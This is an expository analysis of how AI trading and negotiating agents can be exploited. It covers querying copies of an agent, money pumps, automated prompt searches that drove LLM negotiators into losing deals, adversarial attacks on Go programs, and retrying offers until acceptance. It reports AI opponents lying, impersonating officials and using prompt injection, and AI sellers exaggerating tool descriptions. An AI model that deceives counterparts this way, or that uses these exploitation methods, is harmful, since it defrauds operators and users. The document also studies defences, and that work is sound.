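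Copies are especially useful for learning how an agent will react to news. An exploiter can write a news item, put it in the copy's prompt and read off the new price, and he can do this for every piece of news he thinks likely before any of it happens. To learn how a person will react to bad news, he has to wait for the news or ask a hypothetical question, and people's guesses about their own reactions are often wrong.

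Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that he would find mistakes in some models. In one of their tests, a model received starting probabilities for several invented proteins, a description of how each behaves, and then the results of experiments. Without a reasoning step, the models' probabilities were far from correct after a few results. In one case, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.967. With reasoning switched on, it gave 0.967. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore make the agent easier to exploit.

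The second trade is the main practical obstacle, because the agent must sell a contract on its own future price, which a shop's agent would have no reason to offer. Without it, the exploiter can still sell at $0.70 and hope to buy back at $0.40, but he will lose 10 cents if the news is good. He makes the same 10 cents on average only if the agent is right about how likely each kind of news is.

### How much a preference cycle is worth

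An exploiter can't tell from a list of cycles which ones are worth using. An agent that answered all 4,950 questions about pairs of goods at random would show about 40,000 cycles, since a quarter of all groups of three would form one by chance. But if the agent would answer differently the next time, the exploiter couldn't rely on any of those cycles to make money.

The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, measures a cycle by the amount of money it would yield. It uses purchases rather than answers to questions. Suppose coffee costs $4 and tea $3 on Monday, and an agent buys coffee. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and it buys tea. It chose the more expensive drink each day, so its choices conflict: Monday's implies that it prefers coffee to tea, and Tuesday's implies the opposite. An exploiter who started with a coffee could have sold it to the agent for $4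 on Monday and bought a tea for $3, then sold the tea to the agent for $4 on Tuesday and bought a coffee for $3. He would have a coffee again and be $2 richer. The agent spent $8, so the index is 2/8, or 25%.

For a longer cycle of purchases, the formula is

index = Σₖ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σₖ pᵏ·xᵏ

where xᵏ is what the agent bought when the prices were pᵏ, and the purchase after the last one is the first one again. The numerator is what the exploiter can extract and the denominator is what the agent spent. To apply it to a copy, he would give it a budget and a price list in one session, a different price list in the next, and compare what it buys. Andrews proposes related measures in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which a linear program can compute from the choices alone, without anyone having to say which choices were right.

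A person may want coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday. If so, nothing is wrong with his preferences, and the money pump may not work on him again. A change in wants is a less plausible explanation when a copy of an agent is shown both price lists in fresh sessions with otherwise identical prompts.

### Cycles in the choices of language models

Recent evidence on cycles comes from moral judgments rather than choices between goods. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which was worse. They built six sets of stories at different levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each choice from the first token of the answer instead of asking repeatedly. Where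 a provider reveals these probabilities, an exploiter can do the same and learn from one question both which option the model prefers and how firmly.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. The model followed such a ranking with a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those 8, so models differ a good deal in how consistently they follow a ranking.

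Changing only which story came first produced a different ranking or a different pattern of violations in 26 of 30 pairs of sets. In one pair, the principle that Grok had treated as the worst to violate dropped to second from last. An exploiter decides how to present his offers, so he could describe a swap in whichever order makes the agent want it. This may be more useful to him than a cycle, because it takes only two goods. If the agent prefers whatever he mentions first, he can swap A for B and back again for as long as the agent keeps paying.

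These results don't transfer directly to trading. No one pays to exchange one moral violation for another, and Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning, so enabling it might change the results. When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, although many of the individual sets did not produce one. An operator who checks only the average for cycles could therefore conclude that an agent is safe when particular phrasings of an offer would still lead it through a cycle of trades.

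*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles may arise because a model switches between several orderings that are each consistent. Suppose it ranks three goods in the order A, B, C in a third of sessions, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Then it prefers A to B in two-thirds of sessions, and the same is true of B to C and C to A.

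If one ordering governs a whole session, an exploiter can't complete the pump in that session, but he can spread the three swaps over separate sessions. Each swap would succeed two times in three, so if he repeats refused offers in new sessions, he needs an average of 4.5 offers to complete a cycle instead of three. The pump is still profitable as long as refused offers cost little. Wasson and colleagues tested for mixtures of this kind and found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted a mixture exactly. A mixture may still predict a model's choices better than any single ranking, but it doesn't seem to explain them fully.

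### Whether the agent trades at the prices it states

In the search for a reservation price, the copy accepted or refused offers. In the studies of incoherent forecasts, the models instead stated a number, and an agent may not trade at the number it states. People don't always do so either, since their choices in the preference-reversal experiments conflicted with the prices they stated.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' stated probabilities with their decisions in simplified medical cases. In one session, the researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, they gave it the same case and asked it to choose what to do. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the patient, its choice of action should reveal nothing more about who is ill.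 Suppose instead that the model states 0.6 for two patients and treats only one, and that across many such pairs the treated patient is more often the one with the condition. Its decisions then depend on information that the stated probability leaves out.

Yamin and colleagues found extra information of this kind in the models' actions, but little in the strongest models. For those models, stated probabilities should be a reasonable guide to behaviour, at least in medical decisions. Buying and selling could be different because the instructions would differ. Andrews and Sarkar told the model in their prompt that it was a probabilistic forecaster, whereas an operator would tell a trading agent to make money, avoid certain products or refuse bets altogether.

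The exploiter can deal with this by using stated prices only to shortlist bets. After the linear program picks three bets, he makes those exact offers to the copy, in the words he would use with the deployed agent. Testing each offer five times takes 15 questions and costs about 8 cents at the invented prices. If the copy refuses one, he moves on to the next set. He could also skip the stated prices and train a program to bargain with the copy.

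An operator can run the same search first, with the advantage of knowing the agent's real instructions. When he finds a conflict, he can correct the two prices by hand or have the agent consider related questions together, which worked for GPT-OSS-120B. The model's developer can go further and train it to remove the inconsistency. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against an automated trader that collected a profit whenever the model's prices conflicted, while also rewarding the model for getting facts right. The mean profit from asking in two formats fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for a version trained on the facts alone, and the model answered factual questions about as well. When he left out part of the reward for accuracy, some runs produced a model that priced everything at 0.5. No one can make a Dutch book against those prices, but they are useless as forecasts.

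## Searching for a winning strategy against an agent that does not change

Knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate the sale of a car, covering the price, delivery date, warranty and seven other terms. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The models identified these priorities early in their reasoning but did not reliably get better terms. When only the seller had the summary, the seller did worse than with no information and the buyer did better.

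An exploiter can also find a profitable strategy without knowing the agent's preferences or why the strategy works. He writes several strategies, plays each against a copy of the agent, and keeps the ones that earn the most. He then writes and tests variations on those until his profit stops rising.

This method needs an agent whose behaviour doesn't change while the exploiter searches. If the agent became more suspicious after each bad deal, a strategy that earned $20 in the morning might earn nothing by the afternoon, and the exploiter couldn't tell whether his latest variation was bad or had come too late. People do change in this way, as the subjects who went through a money pump did, but past losses don't affect how a stateless agent behaves if its weights and instructions stay the same.

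### Measuring exploitability

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's exploitability as how much more a best response is expected to score against it than the minimax value of the game. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against that agent, and the minimax value is the score a player can guarantee on average against any opponent.

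Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 a game, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The minimax value is zero, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even against anyone. The best response to this agent is to play paper every time. Paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the agent's exploitability is 25 cents a game.

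The exploiter can discover this without knowing how often the agent plays each move. He plays paper repeatedly and averages his winnings. After about 44 games, an average of 25 cents would be two standard errors above zero, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. But a search only gives a lower limit on exploitability. If he had tried only rock and scissors, he would have broken even with rock and lost with scissors, and might have wrongly decided that the agent had no weakness.

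Trying many strategies also makes it likely that the best-scoring one was partly lucky. The exploiter should test it in new games before staking money on it.

A fair result is harder to define in bargaining, where both sides can gain. One benchmark is an even split of the gains. Another is the total gain, because if an opponent earns more than that, the agent must have accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal.

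### Four economic games

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search against language models in four games. They measured each player's surplus, which is its gains minus its costs.

| Game | Set-up | Opponent's mean surplus before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | The players split 100 points, and each has a cost of 30 | 20.25 to 22 | 39.1 to 65 |
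| First-price auction | Both bidders value the item at 30, and the higher bidder pays its own bid | 4.45 to 14.49 | 16.8 to 29.15 |
| Bilateral trade | The item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40 | 17.85 to 29.1 | 36.75 to 60.26 |
| Provision-point game | Two players each value a project at 70, and it needs 100 in contributions | 14.5 to 21 | 30 to 70 |

The ranges cover six target models. GPT-5.2 played the opponent throughout and was also one of the targets. Each player received a short description of the game, its private values and an instruction to maximise its own payoff.

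The search changed only the opponent's prompt. An automated procedure wrote three variants of each prompt, played them against the target and ranked them by average surplus. It kept the best four and repeated the process, for five rounds in all. Surplus was the only score, so no person or model judged the conversations. Wang, Politi and colleagues then played 20 new episodes with the original prompt and 20 with the best prompt the search had found.

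Starting from a single prompt, this search produces only 48 variants: 3 in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in each of the other three. If each variant plays ten episodes of ten turns, and a turn averages 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, an episode costs $0.10 and the whole search costs $48 at the invented prices used earlier for questioning a copy.

The opponent earned more after the search in all 24 combinations of game and target. The smallest increase was 6 points, against Qwen3-32B in the auction. The largest was 55.5, against GPT-OSS-120B in the provision-point game, where the opponent contributed nothing in any of the 20 episodes. The target paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

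In the bargaining game, a deal creates a total surplus of 40. An even split gives each player 20, which is about what the opponent earned before the search. If the opponent earns more than 40, it has persuaded the target to accept a loss, even though the target could have refused the deal and ended with zero.

| Target | Opponent's surplus before the search | After the search | Target's surplus after the search |
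|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 in every test episode, although its own cost was 30. GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 points on average, while its opponent's average surplus was slightly less than 40. Together these averages add up to 26, but each deal produces a total surplus of 40, so only about 65% of GPT-5.2's negotiations ended in a deal, and it must have lost about 20 points in each one. GPT-5.2 was better than most of the other targets at walking away, but the deals it accepted were nearly as bad as those of the weakest models.

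The same model played both sides of those games, so a more capable opponent can't explain the result. The search had fitted the opponent's prompt to the target, which had only its original instructions.

The confidence intervals for these results appear to be mislabeled. Wang, Politi and colleagues describe them as intervals for the increase in the opponent's surplus, but the interval for GPT-OSS-120B runs from 65.0 to 65.0, and the increase was 44.5. The intervals fit the opponent's surplus after the search. If that is what they show, GPT-5.2's opponent had a mean surplus of 39.1, with an interval from about 25 to 53, so 20 episodes give only a rough estimate of how exploitable GPT-5.2 is.

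### How the opponent won

The search found a mixture of hard bargaining and fraud. The opponent opened with extreme offers, pressed for quick answers, claimed to have a better price elsewhere and asked for the other side's lowest price. In other episodes it posed as an official in charge of the game, invented penalties for refusing, or lied about how the points worked. In the auction, it proposed that both sides bid low, but it then bid higher than it had suggested.

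Wang, Politi and colleagues emphasise that the opponent did not mainly rely on prompt injection, which means slipping instructions for a model into the material it reads. But they labelled several of their groups of messages as prompt injection. The grouping also doesn't show how much of the profit came from each tactic. This matters because aggressive bargaining is usually legal, while impersonating an official may not be. If most of the gain depends on lies such as impersonation, the exploiter's expected penalty P is higher.

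The targets were also easier to exploit than a well-prepared agent would be, because they had minimal instructions and no warning about dishonest opponents. Wang, Politi and colleagues excluded episodes in which a player failed to produce a valid action.

### Repairing the target

The record of a successful attack is useful to the operator too. Wang, Politi and colleagues picked episodes in which the target had ended with a loss in three of the games, or in which the opponent had won the auction at a very low price. They gave these episodes to the target model, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the start of its prompt without retraining the model.

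They then ran the bargaining game again with the same opponent. GPT-5.2's average surplus rose from −13.1 to +9.3, and GPT-OSS-120B's from −25 to +7. The lowest result after the repair was 1.55, for MiniMax-M2.5. All six models now did better than they would have by refusing every offer, but they still earned less than half of the 20 points an even split would have given them.

The opponent was still using the strategy it had found against the unrepaired target, so these results don't show how well the rules would work against a new search. Wang, Politi and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that the repaired targets did well against newly optimised opponents in most settings, though a minority needed further rounds of repair. The results also don't show whether the rules make an agent turn down good offers from honest customers.

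An operator can enforce the most important rule with ordinary software that checks every proposed deal and blocks any below the agent's cost. No message from the exploiter can change that limit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a seller with this kind of check, so that the buyer would learn to bargain rather than profit from the seller's errors.

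They trained the buyer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 802 products from Amazon. After each deal it received a reward of

R = (B − p) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and p is the agreed price. With a budget of $100 and a cost of $60, a price of $70 gives a reward of 0.75. Failing to agree gives zero, and offering more than the budget gives −1.

At first the buyer made opening offers close to its full budget. During the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and by round 20 its opening offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then learned to argue for its low offers, and its share of the gains recovered. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer extracted more than models over ten times its size did, including from stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

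A check on cost prevents the agent from selling at a loss, but a buyer can still search for the lowest price the check allows. In the bargaining game, the same check would have capped the opponent at 40 points, twice what an even split would give.

Low opening offers may work because language models tend to stay close to the first price anyone mentions. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had each model bargain against a copy of itself 100 times. Opening and final prices had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the first price predicted the final agreement much better than the agents' preferences did. A correlation doesn't prove that the opening caused the outcome, but a buyer can test that cheaply by trying different openings on a copy of the agent.

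Ríos and colleagues also found that each model had its own bargaining pattern. As the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits widened, the advantage moved from the seller to the buyer. This happened at a gap of about 50 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An exploiter who knows which model a shop uses could therefore start with strategies that have already worked on it. These models date from 2025, so he would need to check that newer ones behave the same way.

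An operator who tests an agent against a single opponent may miss its worst weaknesses. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses a tournament in which every model bargains with every other as both buyer and seller. This shows which models lead their opponents into deals worse than no deal.

### The Go programs

Researchers had already shown that this kind of search could defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time for the board game Go. Go players place stones on a grid and capture the other side's stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines per move, known as visits, measures how much it searches ahead.

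Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. When choosing its own moves, the adversary could query the copy's network to predict how KataGo would reply. It had no access to the network's weights, so anyone who could run KataGo could have trained an adversary the same way.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Its training took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. If the processor cost $1 an hour, the training would have cost about $490.

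The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that stopped it from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they repeated the training against the repaired program, and the second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before the capture.

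The second adversary won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the best human level. At ten million visits, when a single move can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took 2,223 processor-days, 14% of the total used to train KataGo, which would cost about $53,000 at the same price. Although KataGo was still vulnerable, the rule about passing had forced the attackers to find a much more expensive strategy.

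Human amateurs could beat both adversaries at Go. A program can therefore be far better than people on average and still lose to a strategy that would fail against an amateur.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring trick. The adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version. After another 1,155 processor-days of training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the trick.

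Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training the program to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new program. The third was a Go program they built on a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none held against a newly trained adversary.

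| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No look-ahead | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% | 14% |
| Training on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because KataGo examined different numbers of positions and the last two adversaries started from a partly trained network. Still, the new attacks took much less compute to train than the program they defeated. The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new trick that didn't involve a ring. The one that won 81% still used a ring, of a slightly different shape, even though the program had been through nine rounds of training against such attacks. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against once they understand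 the trick.

The ring also worked against the new type of network, so Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is that Go programs learn by playing against themselves. This training exposes a program to only one style of play and may never produce the positions in which it makes mistakes.

### Sellers that adjust to AI buyers

A seller can search for a winning strategy by rewriting a product's description and watching what AI agents buy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tests one step of this process.

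In that 2025 paper, the researchers simulated AI buyers' choices from a catalogue of eight mousepads. They gave the results to a seller agent, which suggested a new description for one mousepad, using only features it really had. They then measured market shares again with the new description.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let sellers repeat this step 19 times. The researchers took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran each one beforehand to learn which questions it could answer. In each round, AI buyers chose a tool for each of 360 questions after reading only the descriptions, with a new session for every question. Each seller agent could then rewrite its tool's description. The researchers had instructed it to get its tool selected more often, without mentioning honesty.

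The sellers started each round with no memory of the last, but they could read every current description and see how often buyers had chosen each tool. The public listings therefore preserved the results of the search. The buyers had no such record, so they might again choose a tool that had failed hundreds of times if it had a better description.

All five seller models came to write descriptions that exaggerated what their tools could do. With four of the models the exaggeration was mild, and buyers still got their questions answered about as often as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until buyers could hardly tell the tools apart. Buyers then picked the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions. Their success rate fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

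An exploiter would presumably choose the seller model and instructions that worked best. The Gemini sellers exaggerated more when Tang and colleagues told them that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. One sentence asking them to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild. But the buyers in the experiment lacked some of the protection that buyers have in real markets, because the researchers hid vendor names and usage counts from them and told them that every tool cost the same.

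*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's open-source simulation of a market run by AI agents, lets researchers compare more openly dishonest tactics, such as fake credentials, psychological persuasion and injected instructions, in markets with more or less competition. It also tests whether agents favour offers because of their search ranking or order of arrival. If agents favour the offers that arrive first, a seller may gain more from replying quickly than from improving his offer.

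Searching for an attack doesn't always bring large gains. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a barter market of 18 agents that remembered their trading partners and could ask a neutral mediator to carry out a trade. They then improved the prompts of disruptive agents over six versions. The most disruptive version reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, and the market kept working. Six versions is a short search, and a longer one might have done more damage.

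### One strategy and one repair for every copy

The exploiter can use a winning strategy on every copy with the same weights and instructions, so he pays for the search only once, as in the first worked example. If each point in the bargaining game were worth $1, the strategy found against GPT-OSS-120B would earn $44.50 more per deal than the opponent's original prompt, so two deals would cover a $48 search. One deal with each of a thousand copies would bring in about $44,450 extra after the cost of the search.

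Other people can use the strategy without running a search themselves. One of the researchers on the first Go project, an expert player, learned the ring trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other players have since beaten several Go programs in the same way.

The strategy may work much worse on a different model. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman Go programs without further training. The expert did better against other programs because he understood the idea and could adapt it.

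Different instructions can also make a strategy fail even when the model is the same, as the repair of GPT-5.2 showed. An exploiter whose copy lacks the rules in the operator's private prompt may therefore find a strategy that fails on the deployed agent.

The operator benefits from having identical copies too. Once he adds a rule to their shared instructions, every copy follows it from its next session. A company with a thousand human salespeople would have to teach each of them, and some would forget. But a rule that makes the agent too suspicious would also reach every copy and lose the operator honest business everywhere at once.

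The exploiter's income then depends on how long the operator takes to notice the losses and fix the agent. He can use the strategy on as many copies as possible in the first hour, which makes the losses easy to notice, or take a little from each over several months and risk a routine update ending the scheme. After a fix he has to search again, though he can start from the strategy that used to work. In Go, retraining the adversary after the developer's fix took about half as much computing as the original training, and the retrained adversary won less often.

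A repair probably lasts longer if a simple rule can prevent the mistake. For example, an agent that never sells below cost can't be tricked into doing so, even by a method nobody has invented yet. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the ring trick in Go, so each repair has protected the program mainly against versions of the trick it had already encountered.

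## Repeating an offer until the agent accepts it

An exploiter may not need a clever strategy. If the agent turns down an offer, he can resample, which means making exactly the same offer in a new session and hoping for a different answer.

People already repeat requests to get a better answer. Frequent flyers advise one another to hang up and call again if they don't like what an airline's representative tells them, since the next one may be more generous. In 2013, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank that approved loans by computer score and paid its loan officers by volume. Officers increasingly ran applications through the system several times to get them over the cut-off. Loans that took more trials were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were adjusting the information they entered. If an agent's answers vary, an exploiter can get a different answer without changing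 the offer.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose an agent accepts a certain bad offer with probability p, and each try is independent of the others. It refuses n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the exploiter has an 18% chance of success within ten tries, slightly more than an even chance within 35, and an 87% chance within 100. The average number of tries he needs, N, equals 1 + (1 − p)N, because he always makes one try and with probability 1 − p is then back where he started. Solving for N gives 1/p, or 50 tries.

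If an offer costs $0.10 to make, as in the first worked example, 50 offers cost $5, so the exploiter makes money on average whenever an acceptance is worth more than $5 to him. An agent that refuses 98% of bad offers is therefore safe only if each exploiter makes a few offers and then leaves. The same arithmetic applies to security. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), attacks that usually fail on a single try can succeed far more often when repeated.

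### Why the same offer gets different answers

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each token, and lowering the temperature can reduce it sharply. Suppose the agent's decision depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the odds are 49 to 1 against acceptance, which makes p 2%. Halving the temperature squares the odds, making them 2,401 to 1, and raises the average number of tries from 50 to 2,402. The effect is harder to predict for a model that reasons before it answers, because an unusual token early in the reasoning can change the conclusion.

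Even at temperature zero, rounding can change the answer. Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". A one-word reply to an offer would therefore probably vary much less than a long one.

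An operator who runs the model on his own servers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of traffic, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version of the method. That version also lets the operator fix the random seed, the number that determines the draws, so that a repeated request gets the same answer even above temperature zero.

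Rounding matters only when two options are nearly tied, so it probably helps an exploiter only with borderline offers. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' grammar and translation, notes that ordinary sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text. At temperature zero, changing the prompt slightly more than doubled the share of distinct outputs, to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and 27% for llama3.1-8b.

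### How often the decision itself changes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether the outcome changed between runs, rather than just the wording. They ran 15 models five times on each of 26 simulated customer-service tasks, such as refunds and cancellations, and on 165 general research tasks. They set the temperature to zero, except for reasoning models that don't let users set it.

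Each task's consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it falls towards 0 as successes and failures become equally common. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Average scores were low for all the models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

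Some models' results vary much more between runs than others'. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share with changed results ranged from 18% for a GPT model to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares agents on programming tasks over five runs each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five runs for only 9, while GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and on all five runs for 15. Someone who can retry and keep the best result would get more from Opus 5.5, even though Astra is more dependable.

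These tests measure success at a task rather than willingness to accept a bad deal. Some decisions may hardly vary between runs. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts were identical across five runs.

### How retries raise the price

The exploiter can also use retries to get a better price. Suppose he is selling to an agent that values an item at v and accepts a price x with probability

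p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − v)/s))

The agent accepts a price of v half the time, and s determines how quickly the acceptance rate falls as the price rises above v. If v is $100 and s is $5, the agent accepts $105 about 27% of the time, $110 about 12%, and $120 about 2%.

For an even chance of a sale in n tries, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal one half. When n is large, this means that p is about 0.69/n, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Setting p(x) equal to 0.69/n gives

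x ≈ v + s ln(n/0.69)

With 1,000 tries, the exploiter has an even chance of selling the $100 item for about $136. With 100 tries the price is about $125, and with 10,000 it is about $148. Each tenfold increase in tries adds about $11.50.

The highest price he can reach isn't the most profitable. At $0.10 per offer, 1,000 offers cost $100, far more than the extra $36. He needs 1/p(x) offers on average to get price x, so his best price maximises x − c/p(x), where c is the cost of an offer. That price is x = v + s ln(s/c).

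| Cost of one offer | Most profitable price | Average number of offers | Average cost of all offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $108.05 | 6 | $6.00 |
| $0.10 | $119.56 | 51 | $5.10 |
| $0.01 | $131.07 | 501 | $5.01 |

At $0.10 per offer, he ends up about $15 better off than if he had kept offering $100 until the agent accepted. As offers get cheaper, he makes more of them and gets a higher price, but his total spending barely changes.

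The results depend heavily on how the agent behaves at prices it almost never accepts. If acceptance followed a normal distribution with the same spread, 1,000 tries would give an even chance of a sale at about $129 instead of $136, and 10,000 tries at about $135 instead of $148. The two curves differ by less than three percentage points at every price, so an ordinary test could easily fail to tell them apart. If the operator's software blocks every purchase above $110, p is zero above that price and repeating the offer won't help.

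### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that p is the same for every agent and every offer. Suppose instead that half of agents accept an offer 4% of the time and the other half never accept it. The average is still 2%, but the exploiter's chance of success after 100 tries with one agent is 49% rather than 87%. Each refusal makes it more likely that the agent is one that never accepts.

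In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the Claude Sonnet model tried 87 tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of the runs. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have passed about 66% of them at least once. It passed 24 tasks, or 28%, at least once, and 12 of those all five times. About three-quarters of the variation in its results came from differences between tasks, which repetition can't change.

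An exploiter who doesn't know which wording works should therefore vary it. Suppose he has ten ways of phrasing an offer, nine of which never work and one of which works 20% of the time. If he picks one at random and repeats it 100 times, he has about a 10% chance of success. If he tries each phrasing ten times, he has an 89% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for requests with different probabilities:

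chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The exploiter can test different phrasings of a bad offer on a copy of the agent to find the one it accepts most often. If the copy accepts an offer once, the deployed agent may still refuse it, because each response is partly random. But if the copy accepts one phrasing 20% of the time and never accepts the others, the deployed agent will probably also accept that phrasing more often.

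The formula also fails if refusals affect later answers. Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, with a fixed probability of success, and exclude methods that use the history of earlier attempts. If a customer repeats an offer within one session, the agent can see that it has already refused. If p starts at 2% and halves after each refusal, the exploiter's total chance of success is only about 4%, however many times he tries. An operator could also make later tries useless by recording the first answer to an offer and returning it each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, propose something similar for payments that an agent might otherwise make twice. Repeats can be difficult to recognise, however. They found that an agent retrying a request words it slightly differently, so other services treat it as new.

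### Predicting many tries from a few

A short test can't show an operator that his agent will keep refusing an offer over thousands of tries. If the agent refuses 100 times in a row, he can be about 95% confident that p, its chance of accepting on each try, is below 3%. But if p is 3%, an exploiter needs only 33 tries on average.

Researchers have studied the same problem in mathematics and programming, where pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries. In 2024, Brown and colleagues sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem and fitted power laws to the results. Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2025 where a power law can come from, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates their result. When k is large, the share of problems still unsolved depends almost entirely on how many problems have a chance of success per try, p, close to zero. If the number of problems with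 a given p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b).

Suppose that p varies across offers and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes b equal to 1. After k tries at each offer, the agent has still not accepted 1/(k + 1) of the offers, or about 9% after ten tries. If every offer had a p of 50%, which is the same average, only 0.1% would still be unaccepted after ten tries.

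Kazdan and colleagues argue that fitting a power law to a small number of tries can mislead, because the curve may fall quickly at first and much more slowly later. They instead assume that p varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the observed successes and failures. They also use more of their tries on the hardest problems. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual tries per problem.

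*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that any such prediction depends on the assumed curve. If researchers try every problem n times, the results generally don't determine what would happen after more than n tries, even if they test an unlimited number of problems. Testing more problems gives a more precise estimate of how often each number of successes occurs, but it doesn't distinguish a p of one in a thousand from a p of one in a million when both usually give zero successes.

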